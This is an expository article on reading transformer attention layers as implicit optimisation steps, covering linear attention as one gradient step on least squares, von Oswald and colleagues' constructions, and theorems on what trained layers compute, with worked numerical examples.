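# Attention as implicit optimisation: when a transformer layer is a step toward minimising a loss

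## What it means to call a layer an optimisation step

A transformer is a neural network that represents a piece of text as a sequence of vectors and revises them in a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost all of today's large language models are based on it. One run of an input through the stack is called a forward pass. The weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during the pass.

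Optimisation means adjusting some quantity, usually step by step, to make a loss smaller. In deep learning the word normally refers to training, when an optimiser adjusts the weights over many examples. Since the early 2020s, several groups have found that a layer with frozen weights can, during the forward pass, compute what an optimiser would compute on a small problem defined by the input. This has been proved in some settings, but it is much less clear whether it describes what a large language model does. The dispute is needlessly hard to follow because people use the phrase "a layer is an optimisation step" for several different claims.

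### The parts of a layer

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In the original transformer these vectors had 512 entries. Each part of a layer then computes a correction and adds it to the vector already there:

e ← e + f(e)

This is the residual update. It already looks like a step of an iterative method, where the new value is the old value plus a correction, and the optimisation readings all start from that resemblance. (Real transformers also rescale the vectors around each update. Many of the derivations leave this out.)

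Two kinds of correction alternate. Attention moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query vector q, a key k and a value v. A token's query vector is compared with the keys of the other tokens by dot product, and the result decides how much of each value the token receives. In softmax attention, the standard kind, the output for one token is

o = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(kᵢ·q/√d) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·q/√d)

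where d is the number of entries in a key. The weights pᵢ are positive and sum to one, so o is an average of the values. A fourth matrix, the output projection, maps o back to the width of the token vector. A layer does this several times in parallel, with separate matrices for each "head", and adds up the results. In language models a mask limits the sums to the current token and those before it.

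Linear attention drops the exponential and the normalisation:

o = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·q) = (Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q

The weights can now be negative or larger than one. Engineers like this variant because its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while that of softmax attention grows with the square of the length. The right-hand side matters more here because the bracket is a matrix that the layer builds afresh from the context, and it acts on q exactly as a linear model acts on an input.

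The other correction comes from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the original design, the non-linear function sets negative numbers to zero.

### Least squares and gradient descent

The small problem that the input poses is usually a regression. Suppose the context contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each an input with its label, and we want a linear map W that predicts labels from inputs. Least squares picks the W that minimises

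L(W) = ½ Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

Ridge regression adds a penalty, (λ/2)‖W‖², which pulls W towards zero and helps when the labels are noisy or the pairs are few. Both have exact solutions, but these require inverting a matrix or something equivalent. Gradient descent is cheaper per step. It starts from some W and moves in the direction in which the loss falls fastest:

W ← W − η Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

The number η is the step size. (Some papers divide the loss by the number of pairs, which only rescales η.)

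An example with single numbers shows how these differ. If the context pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query (the input whose label we want) is 3, least squares gives W = 2 and predicts 6. Gradient descent from W = 0 with η = 0.1 reaches W = 1 after one step and predicts 3; after a second step, W = 1.5 and the prediction is 4.5. With η = 0.2 it reaches W = 2 in one step, and with η above 0.4 it overshoots further each time. When inputs have several dimensions, generally no step size reaches the solution in one step, because the loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others. A preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies the gradient before the step, can correct for that.

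Ridge regression with λ = 5 on the same problem gives W = 1 and again predicts 3. On this context, the output alone can't distinguish one unfinished step of gradient descent from a completed ridge regression. Other contexts can. With the pair (1, 2) alone, the gradient step gives W = 0.2 and ridge gives 0.33. Matching predictions are therefore evidence about an algorithm only to the extent that rival algorithms would predict something different on the test inputs.

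### Learning from the prompt

Interest in treating layers as optimisation steps comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions from examples in the prompt while its stored weights stay unchanged. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the term standard in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. On most tasks, their 175-billion-weight model, GPT-3, did better when the prompt included worked examples, typically 10 to 100, than when it included none. They described in-context learning as an inner loop that runs within the forward pass, with training as the outer loop. This division gives an outer loss, which training minimises, and an inner loss on the context, which the forward pass supposedly reduces. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from training.

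*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates in-context learning with the list "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a language model continues with "dog". Recognition is a good explanation here, since the training text contains plenty of French.

This explanation is weaker when the examples are freshly generated numbers. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave language models regression problems as plain text, with a line for each feature and a line for the output. In one test the models saw 50 examples with three features, only one of which affected the output. Over 100 random repetitions, Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for ordinary least-squares regression, 2.26 for GPT-4 and 5.32 for a random forest, a common statistical method. At least one model trained on general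 data could therefore come close to the accuracy of least squares on a problem of this kind, although we can't tell from the error how it did so.

Garg and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on prompts made of random 20-dimensional inputs and their labels under a random linear function, with a new function for every prompt. Given 40 context pairs, the trained model predicted the next label with a normalised squared error of 0.0006. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, because even the best of the 32 million functions used in training would have left an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. The forward pass must therefore carry out some regression procedure, and the obvious candidates are least squares, ridge regression and a few steps of gradient descent.

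### What is being optimised

Calling a layer an optimisation step is meaningful only if we specify the variable that changes, the loss that decreases, and whether the layer takes one step towards the minimum or reaches it. Some loss can always be found, because for any function f, y = f(x) minimises ‖y − f(x)‖². The interesting cases are those where the loss is simple and has a meaning independent of the layer.

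Most papers treat one of three things as the variable being optimised. The first is the weights of an implicit model, a predictor (usually a linear map W) that the layer fits to the context without storing it as a parameter. The second is either the output or the attention weights of a single attention head. The third is the token vectors themselves, in which case the aim is to find an energy, a single number computed from those vectors, that each update lowers.

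| What is optimised | Loss | Step or full minimisation | Exact for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights W of an implicit linear model | ½ Σᵢ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² | One gradient step from W = 0, step size 1 | Linear attention |
| Output o of one head | Σᵢ exp(kᵢ·q/√d) ‖vᵢ − o‖² | Full minimisation | Any softmax head |
| Attention weights p of one head | −Σᵢ pᵢ (kᵢ·q) − √d H(p) | Full minimisation | Any softmax head |
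| Token vector x, from which the layer computes q | −√d log Σᵢ exp(kᵢ·q/√d) | One gradient step, step size 1 | Softmax attention with tied weights |

The row for the implicit model follows from the formulas above. With keys as inputs and values as labels, one gradient step from W = 0 with η = 1 gives W = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ, the bracket in linear attention. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) derives it this way and contrasts it with the full least-squares solution, which linear attention does not compute because it ignores correlations between keys. The identity holds for any weights, but it concerns keys and values that the layer makes for itself. For the layer to perform a regression step on the pairs in the user's prompt, its weight matrices must extract xᵢ as the key and something proportional to the prediction error on yᵢ as the value. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*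 (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives matrices that do this.

The two rows for a softmax head need no such conditions. The output minimises a weighted sum of squared distances to the values because it is their weighted average. Wang and colleagues therefore classify softmax attention as local constant regression, in which the head fits a constant to the values and gives more weight to those whose keys are more similar to q. In the row for the attention weights, H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy, which is largest when the weights are even. The weights balance a high average score against an even spread. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) and *You Need Better Attention Priors* (2026) both build on this fact, and *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (2017) had already obtained softmax from an entropy term.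 Every softmax head strikes this balance, which limits what we can learn from it about any particular head. The loss for the weights contains no values or labels, so minimising it is not learning in any ordinary sense.

The match is less automatic for the token vectors. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention is exactly one gradient step on the energy in the table if each head uses the same matrix for keys and values, and the same matrix for queries and the output projection. Ordinary transformers learn these four matrices separately. *YuriiFormer* (2026) adds a second energy for the MLP, so that a whole layer descends on the sum of the two. *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (Yang, Huang and Wipf, 2022) had already tried to cover both components, and listed their dissimilarity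 and the unconstrained weight matrices among the main obstacles.

The rows are compatible, and a single softmax head with tied weights satisfies the last three at once because they describe the same arithmetic. The idea predates transformers. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, traced linear attention to the "fast weights" of the early 1990s, which one network rewrites in another as it reads. The energy view goes back to Hopfield networks, models of memory that settle into a stored pattern. *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (2026) summarises a result of Ramsauer and colleagues that softmax attention is one step of a modern Hopfield network. The energy view also goes back to unrolled optimisation. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) recounts how Gregor and colleagues turned each iteration of a sparse-coding algorithm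 into a network layer and then trained the result.

### Three strengths of claim

Even with the variable and the loss settled, "transformers do gradient descent" can mean three things.

The weakest claim is that a layer can compute an optimisation step. One can prove this by giving weights that make the layer compute it, as von Oswald and colleagues did for a single layer of linear attention. Their construction shows what the architecture can express, but leaves open whether training would produce those weights.

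Showing that training finds such weights is harder than showing that they exist, and requires either experiments or a theorem about the minimum of the outer loss. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that earlier work had shown that transformers can implement gradient descent, but that in practice their parameters come from non-convex optimisation over random problems. What training finds also depends on the data. In most of these experiments the model is trained only on regression problems in a fixed format, so it would be surprising if it did not learn some method for regression.

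The strongest claim is that pretrained language models work this way. These models learn from ordinary text, which seldom contains neat pairs of inputs and labels, and their training does not reward regression as such. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that researchers had treated evidence for the weaker claims as evidence for this one. They compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, which was trained on natural text, and found that the two behaved differently. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. They tested gradient descent on all or part of the model's own weights, so their result does not exclude every smaller implicit model that a layer might fit. Von Oswald and colleagues propose the broad hypothesis for transformers trained on sequences in general, but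 they expected their results on linear attention to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

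## Linear attention as one gradient step on least squares

One gradient step on least squares from W = 0 gives the matrix that linear attention applies to its query vector. To use this on a prompt with N context pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query x_q, take the pairs as the data and divide the least-squares loss L(W) by N. A step of size η from a starting matrix W₀ then changes the weights by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀ xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

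If W₀ = 0, only the labels remain in the bracket, so W₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ and the prediction for the query is

W₁ x_q = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

This is linear attention, scaled by a constant, with the inputs as keys, the labels as values and x_q as the query. The derivation is exact and holds for any number of pairs in any dimension. The layer doesn't need to form W₁, because it can compute the dot products first and weight the labels by them.

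### Weights that carry out the step

Von Oswald and colleagues (Proposition 1) give weight matrices that make a layer take this step on the pairs in the prompt. Each token holds one pair, with the label stacked under the input, and I is the identity matrix.

| Matrix | Block form (rows separated by a semicolon) | Effect on a token (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Key, W_K | [I, 0; 0, 0] | Gives (x, 0) |
| Query, W_Q | [I, 0; 0, 0] | Gives (x, 0) |
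| Value, W_V | [0, 0; W₀, −I] | Gives (0, W₀x − y) |
| Projection, P | (η/N) I | Scales the sum by η/N |

The keys and queries ignore the labels, so similarity depends on the inputs alone. The value is the current prediction error. With the residual connection, token j becomes

(xⱼ, yⱼ) ← (xⱼ, yⱼ) + (η/N) Σᵢ (0, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ) = (xⱼ, yⱼ − ΔW xⱼ)

The query's token has no label, so its label slot starts at −W₀x_q, which is zero when W₀ = 0. A layer with a single attention head changes this to −(W₀ + ΔW)x_q, and flipping the sign gives the prediction.

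Other weights can produce the same output. Only the products PW_V and W_KᵀW_Q affect it, and we can multiply one product by any nonzero number if we divide the other by the same number. Anyone comparing trained weights with the construction has to account for these equivalent choices.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, use a simpler version for W₀ = 0. Their value matrix passes on the label with a plus sign, so the prediction appears in the query's slot without a sign change. This works for a single layer, but the minus sign is better if more layers follow. They also prove that, for suitable random data, the single gradient step minimises the outer loss.

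### Changing the labels instead of the weights

A second gradient step has to start from W₁, and a transformer layer doesn't pass a weight matrix to the next layer. It passes on only the token vectors. Von Oswald and colleagues get around this by rewriting the loss after the step:

L(W₀ + ΔW) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W₀ xᵢ − (yᵢ − ΔW xᵢ)‖²

Adding ΔW to the weights gives the same errors as keeping the old weights and subtracting ΔW xᵢ from each label. The layer above does this subtraction, since it updates the context tokens as well as the query.

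When W₀ = 0, the layer replaces the label stored in each context token with the residual, which is yᵢ minus the implicit model's prediction. A second layer with identical weights takes a gradient step from zero on these residuals. This equals the second step on the original data, because the gradient depends on the weights and labels only through the errors. The query's slot accumulates the negated contribution of each step, so K layers carry out K steps of gradient descent. With a plus sign, each layer would add the prediction to the stored labels instead of subtracting it, and the next layer would no longer be fitting the residuals.

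### Two pairs and a query

Suppose the context pairs are ((1, 0), 2) and ((1, 1), 3), the query is (1, 2), and η = 1. There are N = 2 pairs, so η/N = ½. The query's dot products with the two inputs are 1 and 3, so the first layer predicts ½(2·1 + 3·3) = 5.5.

The same layer updates the stored labels. The first input has a dot product of 1 with itself and 1 with the second input, so its label falls by ½(2·1 + 3·1) = 2.5, from 2 to −0.5. The second input has a dot product of 1 with the first input and 2 with itself, so its label falls by ½(2·1 + 3·2) = 4, from 3 to −1. Both labels are now negative because the step overshot. The second layer adds ½(−0.5·1 − 1·3) = −1.75 to the prediction, lowering it to 3.75.

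| Layers applied | Implicit W | First stored label | Second stored label | Query's slot | Prediction | Inner loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.25 |
| 1 | (2.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | −1 | −5.5 | 5.5 | 0.313 |
| 2 | (1.75, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −3.75 | 3.75 | 0.031 |
| 3 | (2, 1.125) | 0 | −0.125 | −4.25 | 4.25 | 0.004 |

The exact fit is W = (2, 1), which predicts 4. The W column is included to help the reader. No token contains its values, but we can recover them from how the prediction varies with the query.

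A fourth layer gives 4.06 and a fifth 4.09. The fifth step makes this prediction slightly worse even though it halves the inner loss. Gradient descent with a suitable step size lowers the error on the context pairs at every step, but not necessarily the error on an input that isn't among them.

### What the match depends on

The construction leaves out the softmax. If we put it back (without the division by √d), the scores 1 and 3 become weights of 0.12 and 0.88, and the first layer's prediction is 2.88. A softmax head whose values are the labels returns a weighted average of 2 and 3, so it can't reach 4 whatever the scores are.

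Von Oswald and colleagues show that a second attention head can partly correct for softmax. When a score s is small, exp(s) is close to 1 + s, so a softmax head computes roughly the linear sum plus an unwanted term that weights every value equally. The second head can subtract this term. In their experiments it greatly narrowed the gap to gradient descent but did not close it. Long prompts may also help. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) treats linear attention as the limit that softmax attention approaches on this kind of regression as the prompt grows. Von Oswald and colleagues also argue that layer normalisation, the rescaling of token vectors that standard transformers apply, discards information about the inputs and labels. Their trained models with layer normalisation did worse than gradient descent.

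The input and its label must also share a token. A layer multiplies a key and a value computed from the same token, so it can form yᵢxᵢᵀ only if that token contains both xᵢ and yᵢ. In ordinary text, they would be in separate tokens, so the sum would not include this product.

Ordinary attention would also include the query's own token among the keys and values. With W₀ = 0 this does no harm in the first layer, because the query's label slot is empty and its value is therefore zero. Von Oswald and colleagues say that one can either exclude the query or assume that W₀ is close to zero. But starting from zero isn't enough when layers with these same matrices are stacked. After one layer of the example, the query's slot holds −5.5, and if the second layer uses that as a label, the prediction becomes −10 instead of 3.75. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context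 learning* avoids this with a mask that removes the query from the keys and values.

The gradient step can start from a non-zero W₀ if something supplies the starting prediction for the query. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) describes a block that does this using linear attention followed by a linear MLP. The block outputs the prediction after one gradient step from W₀, and the MLP helps supply the starting prediction.

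Stacking layers adds the condition that all context tokens must attend to one another. Under a language model's causal mask, the first context token attends only to itself, so in the example its label would fall to 1 instead of −0.5. The first prediction would be unaffected, since the query comes last and attends to every token, but the second would be 4.5. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025) omits the causal mask so that its model treats all examples equally, regardless of order.

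The squared loss matters more for later steps than for the first. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no labels coded as 1 and 0, passes W x through a curve that turns it into a probability, and its gradient contains that probability minus the label. At W = 0 every probability is ½, so the first step is also linear attention, with yᵢ − ½ as the values. For the second step, the layer would have to apply the curve to its current predictions, which linear attention can't do. With a squared loss, the error is W x − y at every step, so the same linear layer can be used repeatedly.

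### A first layer that pairs inputs with labels

The shared token looks the most artificial of these conditions, and von Oswald and colleagues show in their Proposition 3 how a preceding attention layer can satisfy it. Inputs and labels now alternate in the prompt, and each token includes a positional encoding, a vector that marks its place in the sequence. In the simplest version, the encodings for different positions are unit vectors at right angles to one another.

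In the copying layer, each token's key is its own position and its query is the next position. The dot product of query and key is then 1 for the next token and 0 for every other. The value contains the next token's content minus the position code to be overwritten, so adding it to an input's token replaces that code with the label. The copy is exact with linear attention. Softmax can approximate it if the scores are large enough to put nearly all the weight on one token.

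The layer also pairs each label with the input that follows it. These pairs are spurious for regression, so a second head has to erase them, but they might be useful in text, where any two neighbouring tokens could serve as an input and its target. The direction of copying would also have to change in a language model. The mask hides later tokens, so the label's token would have to copy the input that came before it.

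When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on alternating inputs and labels, its loss matched that of one step of gradient descent, not two. Shortly before the loss dropped to that level, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token and to hardly any others, as one would expect if that layer had learned to copy. They could not train the model with linear attention in the first layer and had to use softmax there. Softmax therefore seems useful for preparing the gradient step, even though it interferes with the step itself.

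### Non-linear functions through the MLP

A linear map can't fit a curve, however many steps the layers take, but an MLP placed before the attention layer can change the inputs first. In Proposition 2, von Oswald and colleagues let the MLP and its residual connection turn each x into a new vector m(x) while leaving the label alone. The attention layer then takes its step on

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W m(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

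Starting from W = 0, the prediction for the query is

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x_q), with k(x, x′) = m(x)·m(x′)

The function k is a kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs. Fitting a linear model to m(x) in this way is called kernel regression. Suppose the pairs are (1, 1) and (2, 4) and the query is 3. The best linear map without a constant term has W = 1.8 and predicts 5.4. If m(x) = x², then W = 1 fits both pairs exactly and predicts 9.

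One such block amounts to a kernel smoother, which predicts by averaging known labels according to similarity, except that the weights here needn't sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues consider that description too narrow for deeper models, because later layers reduce the remaining errors. Their simplest deep construction uses an MLP only in the first block, so every step uses the same kernel. The proposition also assumes that the MLP can represent a suitable m. This function must handle all the non-linearity of the problem, and the gradient step does not help find it.

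### The dual form of a linear layer

The algebra is much older than transformers. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace it to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964 on the perceptron, an early neural network. Gradient descent changes a linear layer by adding one outer product (a column vector times a row vector) for each training example. After T examples the layer's weights are

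W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜ xₜᵀ

where xₜ is the input the layer received and eₜ is the error signal that training sent back, scaled by the step size. Applied to a new input x, the layer gives

W x = W₀ x + Σₜ eₜ (xₜ·x)

The first formula is the primal form, with a weight matrix of fixed size. The second is the dual form, which stores all the training examples and runs linear attention over them. The two forms always give the same output.

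Irie and colleagues used the dual form to find which training examples influence a network's output. They trained a small network on images of handwritten digits for 3,000 updates of 128 images each, so the dual form stores 384,000 examples per layer. For each test image, they added up the attention weights on the training examples of each digit. In the last layer, the digit with the largest total matched the network's answer for about 85% of the test images it classified correctly and about 60% of those it misclassified.

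They also trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%, even though the dual form still contained every digit from training. When the network classified a digit, the clothing examples also received large weights and interfered with the answer.

This identity is more general than the one for in-context regression, since it holds for any loss, any number of steps and any linear layer inside a deep network. But the values are error signals, which are known only after the training has been run. For a squared loss and a first step from W₀ = 0, the error signals are the labels times η/N, and a layer can read the labels directly from the prompt. For later steps, the signals depend on earlier predictions, so the transformer needs another layer for each step. Later work applied the dual form in reverse to interpret attention in GPT models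 as a weight update, but the identity alone does not justify this interpretation.

### One sum, several names

In the older fast-weight reading of linear attention, the same matrix grows token by token:

W ← W + v kᵀ

Schlag and colleagues treat the matrix as a memory that stores a value under a key, and they list predecessors going back to Hebb's 1949 proposal that connections between cells strengthen when the cells are active together. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) identifies the update with Kohonen's correlation matrix memories of 1972. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) still calls the matrix an associative memory with a Hebbian rule, and notes that later entries can obscure an earlier value but never revise it.

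A memory of this kind returns a stored value exactly if the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other. Otherwise the entries interfere. Storing the two pairs of the example gives W = (5, 3), and looking up the first input, (1, 0), returns 5 when the stored label was 2. The extra 3 comes from the second pair, whose input overlaps with the first. As Schlag and colleagues note, there can be no more non-interfering keys than a key has entries, so a long text will exceed the capacity. (They replaced the update with an error-correcting one, the delta rule.)

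If the keys don't interfere, one gradient step with η = N solves the least-squares problem exactly. Otherwise, the step doesn't correct for their overlap, and the error that remains equals the interference in the memory.

The linear attention update can also be derived as a gradient step on a different loss. *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (2025) uses −(W k)·v, which decreases as the output grows in the direction of the value. This loss generally has no minimum, so it would be odd to describe the layer as solving for one. But the update is identical to the least-squares one, so we could not determine which loss is right by measuring a single layer.

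A second layer can distinguish the squared loss from the loss −(W k)·v. In the example, repeating the step for −(W k)·v would add the same 5.5 again and predict 11. Writing the same pairs into a Hebbian memory a second time would also double its output. Gradient descent on the squared loss predicts 3.75, because the first step changed the stored labels. Evidence that the model subtracts predictions from the context labels would therefore favour the regression reading. That subtraction would serve no purpose in a single-layer model, since the output depends only on the query's token.

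## What one trained layer of linear attention computes

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training produces the weights of the construction. They trained a single layer of linear attention on regression prompts and compared it with a layer whose weights they had set by hand, and the two were almost indistinguishable. Three groups soon proved why this happens for Gaussian data. Their proofs also imply that the trained layer is rather bad at regression.

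### The one-layer experiment

Each prompt contained ten context pairs and a query. The inputs were ten-dimensional, with entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A random linear function, the "teacher", generated the labels without noise, and each prompt had a new teacher. Training minimised the squared error on the query's label. Ten noiseless pairs are just enough to determine ten weights, so least squares would predict every query perfectly.

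The hand-set layer took one gradient step from W₀ = 0. Its only free parameter was the step size η, which von Oswald and colleagues tuned on 10,000 prompts. On 10,000 validation prompts, the trained and hand-set layers had the same average loss and made nearly the same predictions.

They also compared the implicit models. Each layer's output is linear in the query, so its derivative with respect to the query is the implicit W. The cosine similarity between the two Ws was close to 1. A layer that computed least squares would have failed this test, because on data like these the W after one gradient step has a cosine similarity of only about 0.7 with the true W. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of W, so it doesn't test the step size, but they also measured the distance between the two models, which was small.

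The trained layer might match gradient descent only on prompts like those it was trained on, so they also changed the data after training. Multiplying the teacher's weights by a constant did not affect the match, but this is weak evidence because least squares, ridge regression and a gradient step all scale their predictions in proportion to the labels. Widening the range of the inputs better distinguishes gradient descent from least squares, because a step size tuned for small inputs is too large for large ones, while least squares works equally well on both. In this test, the trained layer's loss rose quickly, and gradient descent's loss rose by the same amount.

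In another test, they applied the trained layer repeatedly. At first both methods diverged, because a step size that is best for one step can overshoot when repeated. With every update multiplied by 0.75, both methods lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps. A layer that kept adding its first correction could not do this, so the trained layer must also have subtracted its predictions from the context labels. This subtraction did not have to be learned separately, because the layer applies the same weights to every token and the read-out flips the sign of the query's slot. Any layer that predicts well will therefore also subtract its predictions from the context labels.

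Finally, von Oswald and colleagues averaged the trained weights with the hand-set ones, after correcting for the arbitrary scale of the matrix products. When two networks compute the same function in different ways, a network with their averaged weights usually no longer computes it. Here the averaged layer had the same loss as the trained and hand-set layers.

### How much choice the layer had

An obvious objection is that a single linear layer had little else to learn. We can check this by writing down everything such a layer can output. As Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, point out, only part of each matrix product affects the prediction. From the value and projection matrices it is one row, consisting of a vector a that acts on the input and a number b that acts on the label. From the key and query matrices it is a matrix A and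 a vector c. Up to a constant factor, the prediction is

Σᵢ (a·xᵢ + b yᵢ)(xᵢᵀA x_q + yᵢ c·x_q)

For ten-dimensional inputs, this has 121 adjustable numbers. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two of them contain the label once, and together they make

Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ(bA + acᵀ) x_q

This is a preconditioned gradient step from zero. The other two terms contain either no label or a squared label, so they stay the same if we flip the teacher's sign, while the correct answer changes sign. Since a teacher and its negative are equally likely, these terms can only add error.

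The objection is therefore largely right. The useful part of the output has the form of a gradient step whatever the weights are, and training could not have produced least squares or ridge regression. Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that gradient descent was the best update one layer could make with its limited capacity. The averaging test is also somewhat weaker evidence than it first appears. If the inputs have at least two dimensions, only one setting of these numbers gives a plain gradient step, apart from rescaling, so a layer with the right outputs must also have the right weights.

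Training still had to remove the two useless terms and find a good preconditioner. It could have failed, since the outer loss is not convex in the weights. With some random seeds, the loss barely changed for a long time, then suddenly dropped to the level of gradient descent.

Mahankali and colleagues defend studying such restricted models on the grounds that a large language model performs many tasks at once, and so may have limited capacity for each. This is plausible, but it's a conjecture about language models that experiments on a single layer can't test.

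### Which gradient step minimises the outer loss

The theorem of Mahankali and colleagues assumes that the inputs and the teacher's weights both come from a standard Gaussian distribution, which is isotropic (the same in every direction). The labels may contain Gaussian noise with variance σ². Under these assumptions, every layer that minimises the outer loss computes one gradient step with no preconditioner and a particular step size.

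Their proof starts from the best possible predictor for such data, which is ridge regression with λ = σ². They show that the outer loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implicit W and the ridge solution. The layer can't match that solution, because that would require inverting a matrix built from the prompt. Since the data distribution is the same in every direction, the closest the layer can get is a multiple of Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, which is the gradient step.

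Real data rarely look the same in every direction. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* treats Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix Λ, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction. The teacher's weights are again standard Gaussian and the labels have no noise. The outer loss is then lowest for one gradient step with the preconditioner Γ⁻¹, where

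Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr(Λ)/N) I

and tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances. Suppose there are two input directions, with variances 4 and 1, and N = 10 pairs. The entries of Γ are 1.1·4 + 0.5 = 4.9 and 1.1·1 + 0.5 = 1.6, so the step sizes in the two directions are 0.20 and 0.63. With unlimited pairs they would be 0.25 and 1, which cancels the difference in variance exactly. When there are few pairs the second part of Γ shortens both steps, much as the penalty does in ridge regression.

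The preconditioner also depends on the distribution of the teacher's weights. Mahankali and colleagues prove that when these weights have covariance Λ⁻¹, so that every direction contributes equally to the labels, the best preconditioner is Λ⁻¹ times a step size.

These theorems describe the minimum but don't show that training reaches it. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does for noiseless labels, Gaussian inputs with covariance Λ and standard Gaussian teachers. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on an unlimited supply of prompts. From a suitable small starting point, it converges to a global minimum with the preconditioner Γ⁻¹. But a and c are zero at this starting point and stay zero throughout, so the theorem explains how training finds the preconditioner but not how it removes the useless terms. In an experiment by von Oswald and colleagues,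 training from small random weights with a standard optimiser did both.

A more recent theorem covers softmax attention with any number of layers. Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, prove that training reduces the error exponentially fast to a floor, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. To their knowledge, this is the first such result for softmax layers trained together at any depth. It requires an optimiser they designed for the purpose. More importantly, their network learns one fixed linear map, which it can store in its weights, so it never has to infer a new function from a prompt. We therefore can't tell from the theorem whether softmax layers learn to take gradient steps.

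Goel and colleagues also cite a comparison between linear attention with separate key and query matrices, as in ordinary transformers, and linear attention with a single merged matrix. The two can follow markedly different paths during training. Zhang and colleagues use the merged form, so their proof does not automatically apply to the form with separate matrices.

### The best step size and the error it leaves

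In the isotropic case we can work out how good the best gradient step is. Let S = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ and let w be the teacher's weights, so that yᵢ = w·xᵢ. One step from zero predicts η x_qᵀS w, and the correct answer is x_qᵀw. Averaged over queries and teachers, the squared error is

E tr (I − ηS)² = d − 2η E tr S + η² E tr S²

where d is the dimension of the inputs and E denotes an average over prompts.

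The average of tr S is d. For tr S², we need the average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over all N² combinations of two context inputs. The N combinations of an input with itself average d(d + 2), and the other N(N − 1) average d. Adding these up and dividing by N² gives d(N + d + 1)/N. A layer that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of d, so as a fraction of that the error is

1 − 2η + η²(N + d + 1)/N

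This is smallest at η = N/(N + d + 1), where it equals (d + 1)/(N + d + 1). The step size agrees with Γ⁻¹ when Λ = I. (Label noise shortens the step further, to N/(N + d + 1 + σ²).)

For N = d = 10, the best step size is 10/21 ≈ 0.48, which leaves 11/21, or about 52%, of the squared error. A full step of η = 1 would leave 110%, which is worse than always predicting zero. The layer would need 99 pairs to reduce the error to 10%, though ten suffice for least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues used uniform inputs, for which the same calculation leaves about half the error. Their trained layer matched gradient descent almost perfectly, so it also left about half the error.

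The layer stores this step size in its weights and can't adjust it for a longer prompt. The formula above gives the error for a layer trained on ten pairs in ten dimensions, if its sum is always divided by the actual number of pairs in the prompt.

| Pairs in the test prompt | Error left by the layer trained on 10 pairs | Error left by the best step size for that length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% |
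| 20 | 40% | 35% |
| 100 | 30% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 27% | 0% |

With unlimited pairs, the layer still multiplies the correct answer by 0.48. Zhang and colleagues show that, in general, the excess error has one part that falls as 1/M, where M is the length of the test prompt, and another that falls as 1/N², where N is the length of the training prompts. Only longer training prompts can reduce the second part.

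### Inputs and functions unlike those in training

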